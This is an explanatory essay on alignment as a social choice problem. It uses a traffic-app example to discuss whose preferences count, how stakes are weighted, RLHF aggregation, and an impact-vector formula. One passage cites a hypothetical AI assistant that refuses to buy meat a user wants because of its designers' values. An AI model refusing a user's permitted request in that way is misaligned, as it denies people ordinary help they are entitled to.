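# Measuring an algorithm's impact to decide whose preferences should count

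## The problem of an algorithm that affects several people

Algorithms often affect people other than those who run them. Software can help decide who receives a donated kidney, which streets carry a city's traffic, or what answer millions of people get to the same question. These people want different things, and the designer has to combine their preferences into a single behavior for the algorithm. One approach is to establish whom the algorithm affects and how much, then use that to decide whose preferences count and with what weight. It draws on welfare economics, the study of how to judge outcomes for a whole group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical version of this approach. It starts from the observation that fitting an algorithm to human preferences becomes a different kind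 of problem once its decisions affect more than one person.

For example, a navigation app can send cars along a main road or down a residential street beside it. Ann lives on the residential street and does not use the app. Ben and Cam drive and use the app, and each would save two minutes by taking the residential street.

Something close to this has happened in Piscataway, New Jersey, where officials say that apps divert drivers bound for an interstate highway through a residential neighbourhood to save them a few minutes at rush hour. CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood* quotes a resident whose neighbour waited over 20 minutes to get out of her driveway. That is one person's account of a bad day, and it doesn't prove that the diversion does more harm than good, since three minutes saved by each of several hundred drivers adds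 up to many hours.

This can happen even when the software works correctly. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses route planning as a teaching case and traces the trouble to ordinary design choices. A route planner treats the road network as junctions joined by stretches of road. It gives each stretch a weight equal to the time a car needs to cross it in current traffic, then searches for the route with the lowest total. If travel time is the only quantity in that total, a road lined with bedrooms gets the same weight as a road lined with warehouses whenever cars cross them equally fast, and the calculation leaves out Ann's sleep. Scale adds to the problem. The app relies on traffic data from its users' phones, so it works well only when a great many people use it, and then it steers many of them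 down the same side streets, sometimes to save a negligible amount of time.

When a decision affects only the user, "do what the user wants" is a complete rule. If Ben is alone in his car and wants the directions read aloud, the app should read them aloud. It may have some difficulty finding out what he wants, but nobody else has grounds for complaint. In Ann's case, following the same rule means sending the cars down her street without considering her preferences, though she has the most to lose. Signing her up as a user would not help much, because the app would ask where she wants to drive, and her complaint is about the traffic on her street. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that one person's preferences can also conflict. Ben and Cam, for example, may want one thing as drivers at eight in the morning and another as residents of their own streets in the evening.

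### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, "alignment" means making a system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In the navigation case, the operator is the company behind the app, and Ben is only its customer. The company and Ben usually want the same thing, since the company needs satisfied drivers, but their interests can differ. Bellenguez and colleagues mention, for example, that an app could be designed to favor routes that pass its advertisers.

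Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The program still picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, which makes the same system with the same effects a failure of direct alignment as well. Studying the software alone would therefore not distinguish the two versions of Mark's example.

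Much writing on alignment overlooks this distinction. Korinek and Balwit collect definitions that refer to "our" objectives or what "we" want without specifying who "we" are. Similarly, the essay *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that researchers tend to picture either a single user, such as the lone passenger of a self-driving car, or all of humanity. They tend to skip the cases in between, such as a household robot that serves a toddler, a teenager and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, or a system that manages traffic.

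A commenter on that essay defends the simpler rule for now, arguing that it is fine to align the AI that runs the traffic lights with whoever bought it, because the systems to worry about are far more powerful ones that research labs will build without waiting for a buyer. The argument has some force for traffic lights, since the buyer is normally a public authority and Ann can vote against the people who run it. She has no such power over an app company. The mayor of Piscataway says state officials approached companies such as Waze without success. Jane Macfarlane, who wrote about bottlenecks of this kind in 2019, told Communications of the ACM that she knew of nothing done about them inside the routing systems. Towns can respond with speed bumps, turn bans and one-way streets, but these also slow the residents' own journeys and may push the traffic into the next neighbourhood.

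Economists call what happens to Ann an externality. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines this as a cost or benefit that results from one person's decision and falls on another person who had no say in it. Korinek and Balwit add that an AI system creates an externality only if the beneficiary doesn't compensate the people it affects without their agreement. Under this definition, if Ben and Cam paid Ann a toll that she was content to accept, she would still hear the cars, but there would no longer be an externality, because the drivers would have to weigh her loss against their two minutes. Economists call making the drivers take her loss into account internalising the cost. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a tool for scientific discovery helps people far beyond the firm that made it. Drivers also impose externalities on each other, since every car that joins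 a busy road slows the rest, so Ben's driving affects Cam as well as Ann.

Korinek and Balwit ask that the system's choices reflect the costs and benefits to everyone, not that externalities fall to zero. A city with no through traffic would be quiet but hard to live in. For the system to take these costs and benefits into account, somebody has to put them into a form a machine can use.

### Putting preferences into numbers

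Utility is the usual way to represent a person's preferences. It is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. If Ben's utility is 1 for the street route and 0 for the main road, he prefers the street. Some preferences don't fit into such numbers. For example, someone might rank routes by safety and compare travel times only when two routes are equally safe. These preferences are clear, but there may be no utility function that reproduces them, because no amount of time saved makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

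Asking everyone for a number for every possible outcome would take too long, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe outcomes by their features, which are measurable properties. Two features are enough for the street example. The first is the number of minutes that each driver saves. The second is through traffic, which is 1 if the cars come down the street and 0 if they stay on the main road. The street route has the features (2, 1) and the main road has (0, 0).

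A person's preference vector is a list of numbers giving the value that person puts on each feature. Multiplying each feature of an outcome by its number and adding the results gives the person's utility for that outcome. Suppose Ann puts 0 on the drivers' minutes and −3 on through traffic on her street. Ben puts 0.5 on each minute and 0 on the traffic. Cam also puts 0.5 on each minute, but puts −0.5 on the traffic because Cam's child goes to school on that street. These invented figures give the following utilities, with the main road as zero.

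| Person | Preference vector (minute saved, through traffic) | Utility of the street route |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0, −3) | −3 |
| Ben | (0.5, 0) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Cam | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The framework relies heavily on the assumption that utility is a sum of this kind. The designer chooses the features, which makes the assumption less rigid. If the hundredth car bothers Ann more than the tenth did, the designer can add a feature to represent that. But a feature that nobody thought to include is missing from everyone's utility.

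### Learning preferences from choices

Few people could state their preference vector, but most can choose between two options, which is called a pairwise comparison. For example, Ben makes one when he sees two routes on his screen and taps the street route. A query is a choice between two options that the algorithm has to make.

People are not fully consistent, so a single tap is weak evidence. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by linking utilities to the chance of each choice. Write *d* for the utility of option A minus the utility of option B. Then

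P(A over B) = e^*d* / (1 + e^*d*)

The expression on the right is the logistic function. It equals one half when the two options are equally good and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. Ben, with a difference of 1, would choose the street 73% of the time, Cam, at 0.5, 62% of the time, and Ann, at −3, only 5% of the time. Provided that people waver more when they care less, a statistician can also work backwards from how often someone picks each option to estimate how strongly that person prefers one to the other.

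The model also assumes that a third option has no effect on how the first two compare. The Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* give an example where this fails. A scientist who has already reviewed two papers on a topic is less keen to review a third, so her choice depends on her other papers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons and is the standard way to train large language models on what people prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes its basic form in three stages. First, people look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers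 that score highly.

Now suppose the navigation company did the same with routes, and asked Ben and Cam equally often. Their pooled choices would favour the street 68% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the street about 0.74 above the main road, and training would push the app towards the street. If the company also asked Ann, as often as each of the others, the street's share would drop to 47%. The model would then score the main road slightly higher, and training would push the app towards the main road instead.

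RLHF in this form cannot represent such a disagreement. It assumes that all the choices reflect one true reward function plus noise, so it treats the difference between Ann and Ben as inconsistency. (How pooling weighs strong preferences against weak ones is a separate fault.) Conitzer and colleagues would begin with the "stakeholder population", everyone the system will affect, and choose a representative sample when not everyone can be asked. They note that in practice developers have mostly recruited evaluators through crowd-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

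### Combining preferences that conflict

Even when all three preference vectors are known, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. In a majority vote, the street wins by two to one. Adding up the utilities gives −3 + 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the main road wins. If the shortcut saved ten minutes instead of two, the sum would rise to 6.5 in favour of the street, but a rule that protects whoever fares worst would still keep the cars away from Ann. Under the adding-up rule, the street becomes worth using once it saves more than three and a half minutes. Regulation can also use thresholds. Bellenguez and colleagues cite a French law of 2022 that ties the use of secondary routes to a time saving of at least 10%. Such a threshold implies a rate of exchange between drivers' time and residents' quiet, even if nobody has calculated it.

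Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners even when everyone's feelings are equally strong. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. A points system puts C first. A rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes puts A first. A third rule, which compares the options two at a time and discards the narrowest majority if the results form a cycle, puts B first.

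A better voting rule cannot fully remove the difficulty. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a method of turning any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever every member does, and that its ranking of A against B depend only on how members rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, the only methods that satisfy these conditions make one person a dictator.

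Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. Members of a society agree on many comparisons even if they cannot agree on a complete ranking, and under Korinek and Balwit's definition, an AI system is socially aligned if it respects the comparisons on which there is general agreement. This works for clear cases, since hardly anyone thinks that a shortcut should block the way to a hospital. But it doesn't resolve the dispute on Ann's street over how many minutes are worth how much noise, and a route planner decides questions of that sort thousands of times a day.

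Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid Arrow's theorem in another way, by using utilities instead of rankings. Unlike rankings, utilities measure how much each person cares about an outcome. The framework multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results, which always produces a consistent ranking. This requires someone to choose the weights, and it rests on the strong assumption that a unit of utility for Ann can be compared with a unit for Ben.

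### The steps of the analysis

Nobody can choose those weights sensibly without knowing what the algorithm does to people. Korinek and Balwit call this knowledge a precondition for judging social alignment, and they warn that operators may have too little incentive to acquire it. The analysis therefore begins with effects and comes to weights only later:

1. Find the people whom the algorithm affects, and decide which of them have standing, meaning that their preferences count at all. Ann is an obvious candidate. The parents at the school are another.
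2. Calculate the impact on each of them. The framework condenses what the algorithm's choices deliver on every feature into one list of numbers, the impact vector.
3. Check what that measure misses, such as exhaust fumes on a street where the designers recorded only the number of cars.
4. See what weights present training already gives people. If the company asks only drivers, Ann's weight is zero.
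5. Choose weights on purpose, and set limits on the harm that any one person may have to bear.
6. Guard against misreporting. Under a rule that adds up reported utilities, Ann has every reason to claim −30 when the truth is −3.
7. Test the method on choices that real people have made.

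## Deciding who is affected and which of their preferences count

When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only people living in the city could vote. Many argued that suburban commuters who regularly drive into the centre should have had a vote too. Arrhenius uses this case in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* to introduce what political theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should take part in which decisions. Another referendum could not settle that question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in that one, and so on without end. In his pioneering 1983 article on the problem, Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about its own boundaries.

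The designer of a route planner must similarly decide whether Ann, Ben and Cam all have standing. No later step can correct a mistake in this decision, because a person without standing adds nothing to the total, however much they could lose.

### The all-affected principle

Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004) states the all-affected principle as the view that the people whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have some influence over it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) argues that it is appealing because people without a say in the decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can barely control.

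Arrhenius says that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but that the teachers' hair spray is if it destroys the ozone layer. He also imagines a United States government choosing between two sites for a nuclear test. Fallout from the Nevada site would harm only Americans, and fallout from a site near the border would harm only Mexicans. The government holds a referendum among its own citizens, who choose the border site. The referendum is flawed because it excludes the Mexicans who would be harmed, even though the votes are counted correctly. A navigation company makes the same mistake when it learns about routes by asking only drivers.

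This principle depends heavily on what "relevantly" means. Suppose a café on the main road loses passing trade when the app diverts cars. The algorithm makes the owner's life worse, so she is an affected person, but it is not obvious that anybody owes her a say. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection that arguments from the principle leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. The designer therefore needs a reason for giving standing to some affected people and not to others.

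In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) tries to make the principle more exact before criticising it. In his version, competent adults have an equal right to take part if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. He adds that only harms can create such a right. Whether this excludes Ben, who would save two minutes by taking the shortcut, depends on which route is treated as the default. If it is the main road, keeping him there only denies him a benefit, but if it is the shortcut, he is harmed by having two minutes added to his trip.

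### How the options determine who is affected

Ann's case has the same difficulty. On a simple causal reading, the decision affects her if the app sends the cars past her house, but not if it keeps them on the main road, because then nothing changes on her street. The designer would have to know the decision before knowing whose preferences should go into making it. Lagerspetz sets out the general problem with two people, A and B. One option would change only A's situation, and the other only B's. On the causal reading, only A may take part if the first option wins, and only B if the second does, even though both plainly have something at stake.

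In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin proposed including everyone the decision could possibly affect, whichever option wins. This gives standing to both Ann and Ben. It also makes standing depend on the list of options. If the designer adds a third route past another row of houses, the people living there gain standing too.

With a long enough list, nearly everyone has a claim on nearly everything. Lagerspetz points out that a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, so everyone who might have benefited has an interest in the choice. Goodin accepted this conclusion, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ..." He granted that this was impractical and suggested looking for feasible arrangements that come close.

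Lagerspetz thinks this defeats the purpose of the all-affected principle, which theorists took up to draw boundaries, because the ideal in Goodin's version has no boundaries. That ideal doesn't help in choosing a second-best boundary either. If the whole world cannot vote on something, it does not follow that a country should decide it rather than a town, because the reasons against involving the world may also be reasons against involving the country.

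Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging institutions, which need not also be a procedure for making everyday decisions. Utilitarians, who hold that we should maximise people's well-being, make the same distinction. They can follow rules of thumb such as keeping promises, and use their ideal to judge those rules. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians can use a single quantity to measure how close an arrangement comes to their ideal, while supporters of the all-affected principle have no such quantity and have to balance the principle against other requirements.

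Goodin's answer is more workable for an algorithm than for a state. A route planner can only choose among routes, so the people it could possibly affect are mostly the drivers and those who live, work or go to school along the candidate roads. The framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues also removes the circularity for any given pair of options, because it compares the algorithm's choices with choosing at random. A coin toss between the two routes would give Ann an average utility of −1.5. The main road leaves her 1.5 better off than the coin toss and the street leaves her 1.5 worse off, so she is affected either way. The framework also supplies the missing quantity, the size of each person's stake. Leaving out a person with a stake of 0.01 distorts the total far less than leaving out Ann. But whoever writes the list of options still has a good deal of power over who can be affected.

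Including everybody, to avoid leaving out anyone affected, can let unaffected people decide the outcome. Goodin argued that it does no harm, since people with no interest in an issue would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz tests this claim on a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which a million unaffected people may also vote. Even if the million voted at random, the gap between their two sides would typically be several hundred votes or more, and a united group of 1,000 would lose about one time in six. If the million leaned 50.1% to 49.9% against the group, the group would probably lose. Lagerspetz thinks that such leanings are common, because people vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, and "nosy" preferences about how others live.

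Adding up utilities removes the influence of random votes, because someone who gains and loses nothing contributes zero. Nosy preferences are harder to deal with because the people who hold them do care about the outcome.

### Claims based on being subject to a decision

The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle. Valentini defines it in *Who Should Decide?* as the view that all and only those subjected to a decision should have a say in it. Lagerspetz connects this principle with the historical struggle for the vote. Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. A third option, the affinity principle, favours people who share national, social or cultural ties.

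This principle appears to give a shorter and more definite list, because the law already identifies the people it binds. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, doubts that the list would be short, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. The principle would therefore entitle a great many foreigners to vote on at least those laws.

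The all-subjected principle, applied literally to a navigation app, gives nobody a claim, because Ben can ignore the directions and Ann never receives any. Under a looser version, people would have a claim if the system coerced them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of values its designers gave it. They argue that this is not coercion as long as the user can easily go elsewhere. It might become coercion if the assistant became the standard way to shop. Their discussion concerns users, but the same test seems to give bystanders a stronger claim, since Ben can switch to another app in a minute but Ann would have to move house.

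Another possibility is to leave the decision with the people who now make it and limit what they may do to others. *Defining the demos* takes this approach, by analogy with the ordinary rule that individuals may run their own lives provided they do not injure anyone. Ann would then need a limit on the traffic that the company may send past her house, but not a say in routing. This is attractive when the harm is severe and easy to identify. It works less well as an alternative when the harm is a matter of degree. Like the French 10% threshold, a limit implies how much time a given amount of quiet is worth, so whoever sets it still has to decide whose quiet and whose time to consider.

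In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory. He argues that three things must be settled together: where and to whom a decision applies, who belongs to the deciding body, and which issues are on its agenda. The same applies to software, where a list of the people affected by a decision about one street would be badly incomplete for a decision about how the app treats all residential streets.

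Much of this dispute is about votes, and an algorithm that counts Ann's preferences does not give her a vote. Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for equal voting rights, but accepts that a significant effect on someone's life creates a presumptive right to be heard. Depending on the context, this may mean consultation, a complaint or an appeal. He also allows that the United States government, whose decisions affect him as a Finn, may have a duty to take his interests into account without owing him a vote. Counting a person's preferences in an algorithm's calculation is close to what that duty requires. A claim to be counted in this way is weaker than a claim to a vote, and therefore easier to defend. It also covers people who could not use a vote, such as Cam's child, who has no opinion on route planning but has to cross the road.

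### Equal votes and unequal stakes

Once Ann, Ben and Cam all have standing, we must still decide whether they should have equal influence. David Miller, quoted by Lagerspetz, argues that if the all-affected principle exists to let people protect their interests, each person's influence should correspond to how significantly the outcome will affect them. In *Democracy and proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended giving people power in proportion to their stakes.

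Modern democracies do not weight votes by people's stakes in a decision, and Lagerspetz's history of unequal voting suggests why people distrust the idea. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided its voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors. These systems kept the upper classes in control, and their defenders argued partly that people with more property had more to lose from public decisions. Lagerspetz finds this argument at least consistent. Its weak point was that it used taxable property to measure stakes, since a rule that weights people by their stakes can be no fairer than the way it measures them.

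He also objects more generally that proportional schemes assume everyone already knows what the issues are, whose interests they affect and how strongly, and agrees on a fair way to balance those interests. In ordinary politics, all of this is disputed. People can use equal votes without settling any of it first.

Goodin defends equal votes differently. An elected representative decides many issues over several years, so although Ann may care most about traffic and Ben about schools, with luck their stakes roughly even out overall. Goodin concedes that this argument would probably fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a school or water board, where some people have more at stake in everything it does. Merging a few such bodies may not help, since the same people could have more at stake in all of them.

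The argument for equal influence is weak in Ann's case because a route planner has such a narrow purpose. She bears the traffic every night and gets no extra influence over anything else in return. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions on so many subjects that a user with little at stake in one answer may have a lot at stake in the next. Even then, someone would have to check whether the stakes balance out.

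Whether a designer needs to weight people by their stakes depends on whether the algorithm counts votes or utilities. Votes are all the same size, so a designer who wants stakes to matter has to weight them. Utilities on a common scale already reflect stakes. Ann's −3 is larger in magnitude than Ben's 1 because she has more to lose. Multiplying her utility by 3 because her stake is high would count that stake twice and enter her loss in the total as −9. When utilities are comparable, equal weights make influence proportional to stakes, and unequal weights need some other justification, such as a special concern for people who are badly off.

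### Authorisation weighted by stakes

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, applies proportionality to consent. The axiom is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each person's standing weighted by that person's stake. A more general rule declares a decision authorised when

Σ *s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ θ Σ *s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the stake of person *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if that person consents and 0 otherwise. The threshold θ is above 0 and at most 1, and both sums run over everyone with a stake above 0. In words, the people who consent must hold at least a share θ of all the stakes.

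In the street example, the stakes are 3 for Ann, 1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cam, a total of 4.5. Ben and Cam consent to the shortcut, but together they hold only 1.5, or 33% of the total. With a threshold of one half, the shortcut fails, although it would win a simple vote by two to one. Only Ann consents to the main road, but it passes because she holds 67% of the total.

The axiom itself requires unanimity (θ = 1), and Farzulla treats lower thresholds as relaxations of it, not versions of it. As he acknowledges, the size of a stake does not matter under unanimity. Cam, with a stake of 0.5, can block a decision as easily as Ann, with a stake of 3. Unanimity also leaves the street example without an authorised answer, since Ann refuses the shortcut and the drivers refuse the main road. The cars have to go somewhere, and keeping them on the main road by default does not avoid the problem, because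 Farzulla counts a default as a decision that also needs authorisation.

Farzulla's advice on applying the rule is useful even to someone who rejects the axiom. The analyst should work out in advance who is exposed to a decision's consequences instead of waiting to see who complains, because people whose harm is delayed or suppressed still have a stake. The analyst should also examine the list of options. Ann might accept the quieter of two routes past her house without having agreed that both routes should run past it. When people do not answer, the analyst should calculate the result both ways. If Cam says nothing, support for the shortcut lies between 22% and 33%, so it fails a threshold of one half either way. The result is more sensitive to Ann's stake. If her stake were 1.5 instead of 3, support would reach 50% and the shortcut would pass.

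This sensitivity matters because, on Farzulla's own account, stakes are hard to measure. They can have several dimensions that cannot be compared with one another, and they can be uncertain or depend on the decision itself. People can also misstate them. A measure in money may miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm. The weighting also cannot protect rights by itself. Many small benefits can add up to enough stake to authorise a serious infringement, so anyone who regards a right as non-negotiable has to remove the options that violate it before stakes are added up. The rule does not identify those rights. The rule is a normative proposal in a working paper, and experiments could not confirm it. The paper's formula for predicting friction within groups did worse than a simpler model in simulations, but that result is not evidence for or against the authorisation rule.

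### Which of a person's preferences to count

A person with standing may have several preferences about the same decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Welfare preferences are about how well the person's own life goes, leaving aside other people's welfare. All-things-considered preferences are about what is best overall, including moral and social considerations. Elicited preferences are whatever preferences an alignment technique collects, and may be either of the first two kinds or a mixture.

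Ben's elicited, welfare and all-things-considered preferences can differ. His tap on the street route is his elicited preference. It probably matches his welfare preference, because he gets home two minutes earlier. Yet he may believe that apps should keep through traffic off residential streets, his own included. If the company asked him how the app should route everybody, he might choose the main road. That would not contradict his tap, because he would be answering a different question. Ann has a clear welfare preference for quiet, but her all-things-considered preference may be milder, because she might accept some traffic for the sake of ambulances. The company has no elicited preference from her.

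In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers is a reasonable way to estimate the users' immediate welfare, but a poor guide to what they think is right overall. It also leaves out the copyright holders, to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving a veto. They point out that if most of the people who rate a model's answers for harm are insensitive to some form of discrimination, going by the majority will let it through. One remedy is to select raters whom the harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. Ann, for example, knows better than Ben what the street is like at six in the morning, whether or not she has more right to decide.

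A stranger who lives in another state and never drives through the town might disapprove of shortcuts because he sees them as a kind of queue-jumping. Suppose through traffic on Ann's street has a value of −0.1 for him. There may be many people like him, and seventy of them would change the total for a shortcut that saves ten minutes from 6.5 in favour to 0.5 against, though the shortcut makes no difference to their lives beyond their disapproval.

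Two philosophical proposals would remove some preferences before adding up the rest. The economist John Harsanyi, who gave a well-known argument for adding up utilities, excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that our moral concern for other people rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. His rule would count Ann's wish for sleep and Ben's wish to get home, but not the wish of a neighbour who wanted cars on Ann's street in order to annoy her. It would also count the stranger's preference, because he bears nobody any malice, so it does not solve the problem that the stranger's preference raises.

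The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, and external preferences, which concern what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire swimmers. Counting their preferences gives each swimmer extra influence, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Ann and Ben still count under this test, but the stranger does not.

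If twenty of Ann's friends each put −0.1 on the traffic out of sympathy for her, the loss associated with her sleep grows from −3 to −5. A newcomer next door who sleeps just as badly but has no friends in the town would still count for −3. The quietest streets would go to the people with the most sympathisers. H. L. A. Hart, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), denied that this counts any preference twice, because each friend has one preference and the sum includes it once. On his view, leaving the friends out means ignoring what they want. Hart may be right about the arithmetic, but the newcomer still has a grievance, because the calculation is meant to measure what the traffic does to people, and the traffic affects both neighbours equally.

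Cam is a harder case than the stranger. Cam assigns the traffic −0.5 because of a child at the school, so the score is partly a preference about somebody else's life. If the child also has standing, the calculation counts the same danger twice. If the child does not, Cam's worry may be the only way the danger enters the calculation. It would be sensible to enter the risk to the child separately and count for Cam only the worry's effect on Cam, but in practice it would be difficult to get those two numbers from anyone.

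Recorded choices give little help with any of this. The stranger's preference vector is (0, −0.1), which a resident at the far end of the street might also have if the noise bothered her only slightly. Both would choose the main road with the same probability, so a statistician who had only their choices could not tell which of them was disturbed by the traffic and which only disapproved of it. The designer would have to ask people for their reasons, or use facts about where they live and travel to establish whether the traffic reaches them.

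Such facts do not settle every case. Lagerspetz mentions a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought that his neighbours may have homosexual relationships. His distress may be real, but hardly anyone would let it count against the neighbours. Lagerspetz finds it difficult to define harm in a way that excludes nosy preferences and trivial complaints without having officials tell people what is good for them.

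### Who settles the question of standing

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three decisions in designing a system that follows society's views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers have to make all three at the outset rather than leave them to the AI. Standing has to be decided before aggregation, because a rule for combining preferences needs preferences to combine. A company that trains its app on whatever taps it receives has also made a decision about standing, perhaps without noticing.

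Even with more data, we would still have to decide whose preferences count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether a system that learns values from human behaviour should learn from everyone or leave out people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable. He argues that studying what people do cannot answer this, because what people do and believe may be mistaken.

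Steingrüber and Kevin Baum compare letting the affected people decide for themselves with relying on experts in ethics. Affected people may know better what is good for them, and their taking part may make it legitimate for a system to restrict them in ways they would not have chosen. But any vote or deliberation has rules, such as the rule that everyone takes part as an equal, and some of the affected people may reasonably reject them. A vote cannot justify its own rules, which is much the same regress as in the Stockholm referendum. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor democratic procedures may be enough alone, and they suggest combining the two, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

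This kind of combination seems workable for the street. Traffic engineers can measure how many cars pass Ann's window and at what hours. Ann and Ben can best say what quiet and minutes are worth to them. Neither the engineers nor the residents have special authority to decide whether a stranger's disapproval should count, so the designer has to choose a rule, publish it and give reasons for it. The list of people with standing should also be public, and anyone missing from it needs a way to object.

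## Calculating an algorithm's impact on each person

After deciding who has standing, the designer must work out how the algorithm affects each of those people. An algorithm makes many separate choices, and the same person may gain from some and lose from others. The impact vector sums up all these choices, and combining it with a person's preference vector gives that person's overall gain or loss.

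The calculation is easier to follow with a slightly different version of the street example, again with invented figures. In half of all queries, the navigation app either sends cars down Ann's street as a shortcut or keeps them on the main road. In the other half, it sends them over either the east bridge or the west bridge. The first feature is 1 if the cars take the shortcut, the second is 1 if they cross the east bridge, and each is 0 otherwise. Ann's preference vector is (−6, 1), meaning she rates the shortcut at −6 and the east bridge at 1. Ben and Cam both have the vector (2, 1), because this version leaves out Cam's worry about the school. All three mildly prefer the east bridge, but only Ben and Cam want the shortcut.

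### Welfare relative to a coin toss

The framework describes each query *z* by its feature difference, α_z, which is the list of features of one option minus the list for the other. The shortcut query has the difference (1, 0) and the bridge query has (0, 1). Utility is a sum over features, so anything the two options share cancels out and only the differences matter. If both routes cross the same railway line, for example, the crossing does not affect the choice between them.

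A person's gain from the first option over the second is α_z·θ_n, where θ_n is the person's preference vector and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as for utility. For Ann and the shortcut, α_z·θ_n = 1 × (−6) + 0 × 1 = −6.

The model behind the app also has one adjustable number per feature. These numbers form its parameter vector θ, or its setting for short. The model picks the first option with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ is the logistic function used earlier to describe how people choose between two routes. With the setting (0, 0), it picks each option half the time on every query. With the setting (−2, 3), it picks the shortcut 12% of the time and the east bridge 95% of the time.

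Suppose the app takes the shortcut with probability *p*. Ann's expected utility is −6*p*, counting the main road as zero, and a coin toss would give her −3. The difference is −6(*p* − 1/2), so at 12% she is about 2.3 better off than under a coin toss. The same subtraction works for any person and any query. Averaging over all queries gives the person's welfare:

U_n(θ) = E_z[ (α_z·θ_n) × (σ(α_z·θ) − 1/2) ]

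Here E_z is the average over queries, weighted by how often each one comes up in use. These frequencies are the deployment distribution. With the setting (−2, 3), Ann's welfare is 1.37 and Ben's is −0.15.

A welfare of zero in this formula means that a person is as well off as if the app chose routes by coin toss, which may be quite different from how well off they were before the app existed. If all the cars used to stay on the main road, an app that sends them down the shortcut in 12% of cases has made Ann's street noisier, even though her welfare in the formula is positive.

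### The impact vector

Ann's preference vector is the same in every query, so it can come outside the average. What remains inside is the impact vector, ψ:

ψ(θ) = E_z[ α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − 1/2) ]

U_n = θ_n·ψ(θ)

The first line depends only on the queries and the model's behaviour. People's preferences appear in the second line, where each person's welfare is their preference vector multiplied by the impact vector.

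For the setting (−2, 3), the impact vector is (−0.19, 0.23). Since both features are either 0 or 1, this means that in every hundred queries, the app takes the shortcut about 19 fewer times and uses the east bridge about 23 more times than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the impact vector to a list of quantities that everyone receives, and a preference vector to the value one person puts on each unit, which differs from person to person.

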